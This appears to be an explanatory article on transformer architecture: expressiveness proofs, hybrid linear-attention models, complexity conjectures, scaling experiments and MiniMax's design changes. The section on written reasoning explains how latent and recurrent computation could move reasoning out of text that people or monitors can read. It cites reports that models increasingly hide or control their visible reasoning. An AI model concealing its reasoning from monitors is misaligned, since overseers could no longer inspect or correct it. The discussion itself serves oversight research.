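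Training may not find such a setting. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid on a version of the task in which lines of code swap the values of five variables. As the number of swaps increased from 4 to 64, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the other two stayed near perfect. For models of practical size, this experiment is better evidence of a weakness than the theorem is.

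### Copying a thousand tokens

Recurrent networks have trouble repeating a text exactly, which transformers can do easily. A recurrent network with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, while n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can form Vⁿ texts. If n·log₂V is greater than b, there are more texts than states, so at least two texts leave the network in the same state. From then on it processes them identically, so it can't reliably reproduce both.

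For a text of 1,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, the state needs at least 16,969 bits, or about 2.1 kilobytes, because the base-2 logarithm of 128,256 is about 16.97. Training cannot make a smaller state sufficient for every such text.

Unlike a model with a fixed-size memory, a transformer has no fixed ceiling on how much text it can copy, because its KV cache grows with the text. Llama 3 8B stores 128 KiB per token, about 60,000 times the minimum needed for copying. To copy a text, the transformer only has to find its place in the original and fetch the next token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jelassi and colleagues demonstrated this gap between the two designs in 2024.

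Current recurrent layers have far more state than the minimum. In Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, one recurrent layer has a state of 552,960 numbers, or 1.05 MiB at 16 bits. By the counting argument, that is enough for about 520,000 tokens.

The counting bound is certain, but it greatly understates the difficulty. Problems start much earlier because the layer stores each value under a key. Each of its 30 heads uses keys with 96 entries, so at most 96 keys in a head can be linearly independent. Once a head holds more associations than that, it can't in general return every value exactly, because retrieving one brings in traces of others. In a recall test by Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent network lost accuracy on lists of up to 64 bits, which would fit into four 16-bit numbers.

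### Two theorems about hybrids

Linear-attention layers save memory, which is one reason to mix them with full attention. Merrill and colleagues argue that the mixture is also more capable, and prove it for a task that combines tracking with recall. The input is a list of bits, five pointers to places in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model has to output the bit that the first pointer indicates after the swaps. The same problem arises in a program that shuffles five variables and then uses one to look up an item in a list.

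A hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. A pure transformer cannot track the swaps if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is conjectured. Whether or not the conjecture holds, a pure recurrent network cannot look up the bit when the list is too long to fit in its state. The hybrid's advantage grows if the input includes blank tokens, which give the network extra room to compute. With enough of them, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, including working out whether a nested formula of ANDs and ORs is true, while transformers with the same padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

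The proof depends on letting the factor β in the Gated DeltaNet update, I − βkkᵀ, go up to 2, as Olmo Hybrid does. Normally β lies between 0 and 1. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, multiplying by this matrix turns (3, 5) into (4, 4), so the difference between the two numbers is lost. If β = 2, it swaps them, giving (5, 3). Many hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, keep the narrower range, so the theorem does not cover them.

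In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) widened the ranges in Kimi Delta Attention in a similar way. One of their layers can follow four cups even if every step rearranges all of them, and three layers are enough for any number of cups, whereas the known constructions for Gated DeltaNet need four. But they also cite recent evidence that small errors can build up in such layers over long sequences. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, their version did about as well as the standard one, so the extra power evidently made little difference on ordinary text at that size.

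Ye and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that adding linear layers brings no substantial gain. Their task is a chain of lookups through several tables in the prompt, where the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. For a chain of L tables, L + 1 layers of full attention are enough. With only L − 1 layers of full attention, a model fails even if 2^(3L²) linear layers follow each of them. For two tables, for example, three full-attention layers are enough, but one followed by 4,096 linear layers is not. The proof works by counting how many bits the layers can pass between different parts of the prompt, so it doesn't depend on a conjecture about circuit classes.

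Both theorems can be true of the same model because their assumptions don't conflict. Tracking swaps requires many small updates in order, which suits a recurrent layer. Chained lookup requires repeated access to tables too large for a fixed state, so recurrent layers can't replace attention there. A hybrid may therefore beat an all-attention model at tracking swaps but lose to one of the same depth at chained lookup. The claim of little gain holds for chained lookup, a task that Ye and colleagues themselves call theoretical.

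The theorem also applies only at sizes far beyond practical ones. For two tables, it requires the number of heads, times the entries per head, times the bits per entry, to be at most n^(1/1,024). With 32 heads of 128 entries at 16 bits, the product is 65,536, so n would need more than 4,900 digits. The result shows that linear layers can't replace full attention in general, but it doesn't help decide whether a model that reads a million tokens needs full attention in one layer out of four or one out of eight.

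### Written reasoning adds depth

A transformer can get past the one-pass limit by writing down intermediate results. Each written token goes back into the input, so the first layer can use what the last layer computed. To track the cups, a model can write out their order after every swap, so each step is simple. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a model that conditions on its own output. Other researchers, as Ye and colleagues recount, have proved that a transformer of constant size can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes enough steps. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved, again without relying on a conjecture, that a small one-layer transformer with written steps can solve a chain of L lookups that a small L-layer transformer cannot solve without them.

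This matters to people who supervise models by reading their reasoning. Within a transformer, information moves to later positions and higher layers, and it can return to a lower layer only through a written token. In Llama 3 8B, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 32 layers without going through the text. A longer chain has to go through tokens, which a person or a monitoring program can inspect. The tokens may still be misleading or hard to interpret, since the theorem requires only that they carry the information.

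Other architectures weaken this constraint. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, the looped transformer that runs its 48 layers four times, allows a chain of 192 layers between tokens. That limit is still fixed, but a model that could loop for as long as a problem required would have no fixed limit. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. In a network as wide as Llama 3 8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 17 bits for a token. Each hidden step could therefore pass on almost 4,000 times as much information, in a form that people can't read. Recurrent layers also move some serial work out of the text, so a network like Olmo Hybrid can follow the cups without writing anything.

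Models have meanwhile become better at reasoning without writing the steps down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

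These findings are compatible with the theorem, because a fixed number of layers limits how long a hidden chain can be, but better training can let a model do more within that limit. Since the leading developers don't publish their designs, outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from training and how much from architecture. The fact that a model is a transformer isn't enough to conclude that it will keep needing written reasoning for hard problems.

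### Whether attention must take quadratic time

Theorists had proved that no method could compute full attention in much less than quadratic time, but only by assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with at most k variables each. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT with N variables in time 2^((1−ε)N).

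On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm far faster than that for every fixed k, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. SETH is therefore false, and so is the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences people drew from the two hypotheses may still be true.

The consequence for attention can be derived from another problem, called orthogonal vectors. The problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector in one list and some vector in the other never have a 1 in the same place. Attention can solve this with the first list as queries and the second as keys, scaled so that every shared 1 lowers the score by 4 ln n. Each of these keys has the value 1, and one additional key always scores −2 ln n and has the value 0.

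If a query has an orthogonal partner, the partner scores 0 and has n² times the weight of the extra key, so the output is close to 1. If there is no partner, the n ordinary keys together have at most 1/n of the extra key's weight, and the output is close to 0. A method that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve orthogonal vectors in about n^1.9 steps. Chukhin reports that the conjecture ruling this out is still open, and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to help.

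The table shows what each assumption still rules out, as of early December 2026, for attention over n tokens with keys of length d.

| Assumption | Status | Running times ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | refuted in October | none |
| Hyperclique Hypothesis | refuted in November | none |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | open | none |
| SAT with clauses of any length takes about 2^N time | open | n^(2−ε) times any power of d |
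| Orthogonal vectors conjecture | open | n^(2−ε), even if d is only a multiple of log n |

If a proof derived a limit on attention from SETH by way of the orthogonal vectors problem, it can instead start by assuming that orthogonal vectors is hard. Proofs that went from k-SAT to attention by another route have lost their support, unless someone can rework them.

The orthogonal vectors conjecture itself also still has some support. SAT can be turned into orthogonal vectors by splitting the variables into two halves, listing every assignment to each half, and marking with a 1 each clause that the assignment leaves unsatisfied. Two half-assignments are orthogonal exactly when together they satisfy every clause. This works for clauses of any length, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new algorithms do not refute the hypothesis for SAT with clauses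 of any length. That hypothesis supports the conjecture only for vectors longer than a multiple of log n, which is why the table has two separate rows. The Hyperclique Hypothesis, about finding groups of fully connected points in generalised networks, also supported the conjecture for longer vectors until *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted it.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis as the assumption behind many results. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to help here, because an n^1.9 method for attention would give a SAT algorithm that takes about 2^(0.95N) time, which the hypothesis allows.

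After so many refutations in two months, the orthogonal vectors conjecture deserves less confidence than it had in the summer. Even if it is false, little might change in practice. One of the hypotheses refuted in October concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the new algorithm reduced the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9992. The same improvement for attention would save about 1 per cent of the computation at a million tokens, before counting overhead. Sliding windows and linear-attention layers save far more because they compute something other than full attention, which none of these conjectures rules out.

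### Models that use tools

A deployed system doesn't have to do everything inside the network. A model with access to a code interpreter can write a short loop that tracks a million swaps, or call a program that copies a long document exactly. The transformer's depth then limits only how well the model writes the program and interprets the result. The model may choose the wrong variable or misread the output, and worst-case theorems can't predict how often that happens.

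The one-pass limit applies most directly to components that answer immediately and have no tools, such as a safety filter that outputs its verdict as a single token. Even for these components, the theorem guarantees a failure only on some sufficiently long input, which may be longer than any conversation the filter will receive.

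## Training experiments: how the transformer compares with other designs

A proof can rule out a design for some task, but it can't establish how well the design trains. Researchers test that by training networks with different designs while keeping the text, training settings, and amount of compute as similar as they can.

### What the transformer gained over the LSTM

Before the transformer, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what stays in its state. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, using the same web text and tokenizer for both. The transformers followed the common template of current open models.

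The difference is reported as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of times more training compute the older method needs to match the newer one. If an LSTM needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss that a transformer reaches with 10, the gain is 10. In these experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a target loss of 5.3 to 29 at a target loss of 4.4.

To see why it grows, subtract 1.9 from each loss. That is the estimated loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder falls as a power of the training compute C:

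loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. To halve the remainder, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute (2^(1/0.093)), and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much (2^(1/0.067)). Each halving therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute, at equal remainder, by about 18.

These models were tiny; the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to about 65,000 times that compute, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM and a 3,360-fold gain from all the advances they count. Llama 3 8B took about 55 times as much compute as their typical 2023 model.

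Neither number is reliable. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The transformer's growing advantage is well supported for small models and probably continues for a while, but nobody has trained a large LSTM to check.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, a setting from earlier LSTM work, while the transformer trained on sequences of 128. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They also left out newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer beat the network it replaced, but it didn't test the transformer against the recurrent layers developers use now.

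### Refinements since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "Retro" transformer that undid four later changes: SwiGLU, rotary positions, RMSNorm placed before each layer, and the modern schedule for lowering the learning rate. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.9, but its advantage over the Retro version by only about 1.1.

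The four changes together produced a smaller gain than their separate estimates implied. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed the changes one at a time, the estimated gains multiplied to 3.55, but when they reversed all four together, the gain was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. The parts of current transformers suit one another, which is a reason to distrust any estimate based on swapping a single part.

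Most proposed refinements to the transformer never proved useful outside the paper that introduced them. The classic study is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). According to Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, it tested more than 40 modifications on a model of about 220 million weights. Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly either minor changes or from the codebase used for the test. Narang and colleagues suspected that many reported gains depend on implementation details.

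In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues scaled up ten designs, including several transformer variants and MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. They found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment at Tencent with newer proposals. They trained a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens, then trained versions with one or two changes each, using the same data and training settings. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. Their main measure was the average score on twelve tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

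Two runs of the same design rarely score the same, because training starts from random weights. To measure this variation, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got averages of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. A change that gains 0.2 points may therefore have had no effect. Using a threshold of two standard deviations from the baseline's mean, they found that six changes were better, six were worse, and seven were within the noise.

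Testing 19 changes also raises the risk of false alarms. If all of the changes were useless and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 19. Two improvements were still statistically significant after the correction. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which normalises before attention and after the feed-forward layer, gained 0.7. In a model with 3 billion weights, however, HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts within the first 3,500 of 44,000 training steps.

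The surviving results are weaker than they appear, because the correction treats a spread estimated from three runs as exact. Softpick had three runs of its own, and a test that allows for so few runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 to apply the correction gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the other hand, seven of the more promising changes trained successfully at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at that size, so if that run was unusually poor, all seven changes would look better than they are.

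### Similar losses, different scores

Narang and colleagues compared models mainly by how well they predicted text in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues found cases where this measure is badly misleading. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function that weights each earlier token separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Its loss was 2.55, close to the baseline's 2.49, but its average score was 32 per cent, compared with 48 for the baseline. SSMax, another substitute for softmax, had a loss of 2.56 but scored only 6 points below the baseline.

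A model can fail to look up earlier words and still have only a slightly higher loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few tokens depend on finding one particular earlier word. Suppose one token in fifty does, and a model that fails at the lookup gives the right token a probability 20 times lower. The loss at that token rises by 3, but the average rises by only 0.06, which is about the difference between sigmoid attention and the baseline.

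The test scores fit this explanation. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a story passage, sigmoid attention's accuracy fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. Together with the losses of 3 to 8 points that the paper reports on the other eleven tests, this would lower the average by at most 11 points, not the 16 the paper gives, though either drop is large.

A change that fails in small models trained with a fixed recipe can also still work elsewhere. In this experiment, attention residuals, which Kimi K3 uses in place of the plain residual connection, raised the loss by 13 per cent and lowered the average score by 6 points. Moonshot still built K3, a leading model with 2.8 trillion weights, around a version of them that groups layers into blocks. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of 1 to 3 billion weights trained with one recipe, and K3 is a good reason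 not to apply it more widely.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones is a bigger change than adjusting softmax. The largest matched comparison is between two models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), each with about 7 billion weights. Olmo 3 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and sliding-window attention in the rest. For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, and pretrained the model on 6 trillion tokens. Both models use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, so the experiment compares Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention rather than with full attention.

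Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on ordinary web text with 35 per cent fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the percentage savings in compute were similar to those in tokens.

At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind in code and general question answering. After mid-training, a further stage on selected data, it led in all five main groups of tests, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. It also scored higher on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, with 76.9 at 64,000 tokens against Olmo 3's 70.9 when both used the same method for extending the context.

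The hybrid also had a different learning-rate schedule from the transformer and trained on a newer mix of data, which Ai2 had assembled for a larger Olmo 3 model. Early tests on the older mix showed similar trends, but they covered only the beginning of training. With one full run of each model, it is impossible to tell how much of the 49 per cent is due to the recurrent layers.

For that reason, the smaller experiments in the same report are more informative about the cause. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent networks at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion weights, with identical data and settings. They then fitted the results to a standard formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

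L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unavoidable loss, and the other two terms are the added loss from having too few weights and too little data. With all five constants free to vary, the estimates favoured the hybrid, but the differences between the constants were not statistically conclusive, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Merrill and colleagues then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design. This gave B = 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

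The exponent magnifies the small difference in B. To reduce the data term to the same level, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid. The full formula predicts that the hybrid's token savings rise from 1.3 times at a billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. Unlike in the LSTM experiment, the exponents were too similar to tell apart, so there is no sign that the advantage grows without limit. The projections are also uncertain. At 10²² FLOP, the predicted loss is 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

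The results of the comparison changed after post-training. Merrill and colleagues applied part of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid, ending with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows some of the scores after that last stage.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 79.6 | 72.9 |
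| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| AlpacaEval 3 (open-ended requests) | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell well behind in mathematics. A developer who cared most about mathematical reasoning would have had little reason to prefer it, regardless of any savings in pretraining.

### Hybrids at Meta and in the Ring models

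Two other teams published scaling studies of hybrids in October 2025. One study, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), came from Meta and has since been revised. The team trained models of about a billion weights, each with 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of compute. Its hybrids combined attention with Mamba 2, another type of recurrent layer. One hybrid places two attention layers among 11 Mamba layers. The other has two layers in which half the heads use attention and half use Mamba. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned each model on several tasks, including summarizing long government reports (GovReport) and answering trivia questions with supporting documents (TriviaQA).

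| Design | Loss | Average of short tests | GovReport | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.750 | 52.0 | 20.6 | 51.9 |
| Mostly sliding windows | 2.724 | 53.8 | 18.9 | 52.0 |
| Mamba only | 2.736 | 53.5 | 13.1 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0 | 19.6 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, split layers | 2.709 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 51.0 |

Every other design had a lower loss than the full-attention transformer, partly because full attention uses more compute per token. The same compute trained the transformer on 60 billion tokens and the others on 71 to 73 billion. But both hybrids still had a lower loss than the transformer when all the models trained on 60 billion tokens.

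The Mamba row shows that the network without attention beats the transformer on loss and on the short tests, but is far behind on the two tasks that require finding details in long documents. Two attention layers were enough to close nearly all of that gap. In another test, Bae and colleagues hid a seven-digit number in a long text. The transformer's accuracy fell to almost zero once the text exceeded the 8,000 tokens used in training, while both hybrids still did well at up to about one and a half times that length.

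In *Every Attention Matters*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments behind Ring-linear, a family of open-weight hybrids with up to 104 billion weights. They fitted curves of loss against training compute and found that the hybrid had lower loss than full attention across the whole range. They also found that a network with only linear attention was weak at retrieval, as the Meta team had found with Mamba.

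The three teams disagree on the best ratio of recurrent to attention layers. Merrill and colleagues got the best results at larger sizes with three to one. Bae and colleagues got the lowest loss with one to one, but recommend about five to one as a compromise between loss and speed. Han and colleagues chose seven to one for their larger model. Since hybrids with very different ratios all beat the pure transformer, the exact ratio probably matters little for average loss.

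### Where the hybrid predicts better

Ai2 later compared its two 7-billion-weight models token by token on prose, code and markup. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower than Olmo 3's on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, and about 0.02 lower on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Olmo Hybrid had no lead on closing brackets. Its lead also shrank towards zero when the next token completed a phrase that had already appeared in the passage, and was smaller for longer phrases.

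This fits the idea that recurrent layers help to follow what a text is about and attention helps to copy from it. A comparison of three models with a billion weights also supports this idea. The purely recurrent network did better than the transformer on words that carry meaning and were not repeats, but worse than both the transformer and the hybrid on repeated tokens.

Ai2 concludes that a single overall loss is too coarse for comparing architectures, and recommends measuring loss on selected kinds of token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) addresses the same concern by fitting separate scaling curves for short and long contexts. It compares a full-attention transformer with six hybrids, at sizes from 15 million weights upwards. Much of the older evidence for and against particular designs consists of overall losses, so it may not reveal weaknesses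 on some kinds of token or at some context lengths.

### The best design known, or one good option

The hybrid experiments are evidence against using full attention in every layer, which is what some people may mean when they call attention the best design known. Three teams, using different data and different recurrent layers, all found mixtures of attention and recurrent layers that reached a lower loss than full attention for the same compute. Two of the teams were developing hybrids for release and so had some interest in the result, but the Meta study found the same advantage.

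The claim may instead be that a language model needs some attention, and the evidence so far supports this. A model can reach a low average loss without attention. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the purely recurrent network slightly beat the transformer at all seven sizes on a combined measure of mathematics, code and question answering, though it had somewhat more weights. But networks without attention keep failing when they have to retrieve something exactly, and no one in these studies fixed that without adding attention layers.

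Attention looks like the best known method for exact lookup and one of several good options for other tasks. The differences among those options are small. At equal compute, the Meta team's best hybrid had a loss 0.04 lower than full attention, and Ai2 projects token savings of less than twofold. The LSTM, by contrast, needed 29 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest target, and the gap was widening. The field would probably have made similar progress if it had settled on hybrids in 2017, but might not have if it had stayed with LSTMs.

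This judgement rests on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, apart from the larger Ring and Kimi models, which have no matched transformer to compare with. Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion weights, but without that comparison we can't tell how much its linear-attention layers contributed. The experiments also test a narrow range of alternatives. All the hybrids keep the transformer's feed-forward layers, its residual connections in some form and next-token prediction, so the experiments don't rule out a better design without those features.

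### Recipes tuned for the transformer

Researchers have spent years finding learning rates, optimisers and data that suit transformers. A new design trained with the same settings may do worse than it could, in which case part of the transformer's apparent superiority would come from those years of tuning.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long thought SGD, a simple rule for updating weights, was inherently worse than the more elaborate Adam for training transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Implementation can matter as much as settings. Merrill and colleagues found Mamba 2 far worse than the transformer at every size, with 2.39 bits per byte against 0.68 at a billion weights (lower is better). Bae and colleagues found the two almost level. A difference that large almost certainly comes from the software or the settings. Han and colleagues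 lowered their hybrid's loss by about 0.04 just by changing how quickly the memory in different heads fades, as much as the Meta team's best hybrid gained over full attention.

Better tuning doesn't always make a design competitive. According to Zhao and colleagues, Narang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer repeatedly, and 23 still did worse than the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM with a recipe from earlier LSTM research and tuned its learning rate separately. Borrowed settings alone are therefore unlikely to explain a 29-fold gap, even if better settings would reduce it.

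The objection therefore applies most strongly to Zhao and colleagues' negative results, since they deliberately did not tune settings for individual changes. HybridNorm, for example, might train at 3 billion weights with a lower learning rate. If the hybrids beat the transformer even with settings chosen for the transformer, they should lead by more with their own settings, unless the newer data in the Olmo comparison explains that lead.

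It also offers a plausible explanation for Olmo Hybrid's poor mathematics scores. Before preference training, both Olmo models scored 6.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Preference training, which used data that Ai2 had prepared for Olmo 3, raised Olmo 3's score to 23.5 per cent but the hybrid's to only 10.1 per cent. Merrill and colleagues expect that data adapted to the hybrid would help. They also found that the hybrid's scores were sensitive to the software that generates the answers, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

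## Developers' reports: the cost of leaving the standard design

A design that trains well must also run fast on existing chips and software, and developers who have tried alternatives report that speed can be harder to achieve. The fullest record comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. Between January 2025 and June 2026, it released a model with mostly linear attention, went back to full attention, and then moved to sparse attention.

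### M1: linear attention in seven layers out of eight

MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. It was built on MiniMax-Text-01, released that January, whose 80 layers repeat a pattern of seven layers of lightning attention, a type of linear attention, followed by one full-attention layer. This design reduces the computation needed for long answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that writing 100,000 tokens takes about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek R1 would need.

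The saving required a lot of engineering. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on the earlier model, existing software for training and running large models was optimised mainly for softmax attention, so MiniMax had to completely redesign the software for both tasks.

The idea behind linear attention was already nine years old. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and computing KᵀV first avoids the table of scores for every pair of tokens. For a million tokens and heads of 128 entries, this takes about 8,000 times fewer multiplications. But the causal mask forces the model to add up the products of keys and values one token at a time, which graphics chips do inefficiently. *MiniMax-01* suggests that this is why none of the leading open models had adopted the method. Lightning attention splits the text into blocks, uses the ordinary masked table within each block, and carries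 a running sum from one block to the next.

M1 had another problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model generates answers and is updated to favor the ones that score well. One program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and both should compute the same probability for each token. In M1, the kernels (the low-level routines that run on the chip) worked at different precision in the two programs, and the rewards did not grow until MiniMax fixed the mismatch. The full run then took three weeks on 512 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

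### M2: back to full attention

MiniMax's M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Users asked why the company had gone back to the older design, and Haohai Sun answered on behalf of the pretraining team in a post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Sun's main reason was quality. MiniMax's hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the result of one step determines what to look up next. The team devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but still didn't know whether those tests would predict real performance at an even larger scale. Neither Sun nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, gives scores for the deficit, so outsiders can't judge how large it was.

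The other reasons concern the compute needed to run the model. Sun calculates that linear attention should need less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but only if the software can use the same shortcuts for both.

One such shortcut is low precision, which saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. In a KV cache, each key or value is rounded once, but a linear-attention layer keeps updating the same running summary, so rounding errors can build up. Sun describes linear attention as far more sensitive to precision than full attention.

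Prefix caching saves work when many requests begin with the same text, as when a coding assistant repeatedly returns to the same files. With full attention, the software can keep the cache for that text and cut it off at any token, because every token has its own keys and values. The running summary in a linear layer can't be cut this way, so the software has to save a copy at every point from which it may need to continue. In Kimi K3, by the estimates given earlier, one copy of the linear layers' state takes as much memory as the rest of the cache uses for nearly 8,000 tokens.

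Speculative decoding has a similar difficulty. A small, fast component drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. With full attention, the software discards the keys and values of the rejected tokens. A linear attention layer has already mixed the rejected tokens into its summary, so the software must restore an earlier copy of the summary or recompute it.

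All these problems seemed solvable to Sun. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also calls them implementation constraints rather than inherent limits of every efficient-attention method. M2's success doesn't settle the matter, because M2 also had half as many weights as M1, smaller and more numerous experts, and different training data. MiniMax published no version of M2 with lightning attention for comparison.

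### M3: sparse attention on a standard base

MiniMax did not return to linear attention for M3, which has about 428 billion weights and uses 23 billion per token, according to MiniMax's model card. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that keeps grouped-query attention and adds an indexer that needs only two extra matrices per layer. For each token and each group of heads, the indexer picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and attention uses only those 2,048 tokens. Lai and colleagues kept softmax attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

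They tested the mechanism in a 109-billion-weight model trained on 3 trillion tokens. It scored about as well as the same model with full attention, while using 28.4 times less computation for attention at a million tokens. Their cost formula shows where the saving comes from. With 64 heads of 128 entries, full attention over N tokens costs 2 × 64 × 128 × N², or 16,384N² operations. The sparse version costs

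4 × 128 × N² + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 × N

if the indexer's vectors also have 128 entries. The first term is the indexer, which still compares every token with all the earlier ones. The second is the attention itself, which comes to 64N² when N is 1,048,576. The total is then 576N², and 16,384/576 is 28.4. The indexer accounts for eight-ninths of the remaining cost, so the saving can never exceed 32-fold, however long the text. VentureBeat called the design sub-quadratic, but its cost still grows with the square of the length.

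The measured speed-ups are smaller than a factor of 28.4, because selecting blocks takes time and the chip has to fetch data in a less regular pattern. At a million tokens, the test model processed a prompt 14.2 times faster than with full attention and wrote its answer 7.6 times faster. MiniMax's launch post reports that M3 processes prompts more than 9 times faster and writes answers more than 15 times faster, with a twentieth of the computation per token. Those figures compare M3 with the previous generation, so they also reflect every other difference between the two models.

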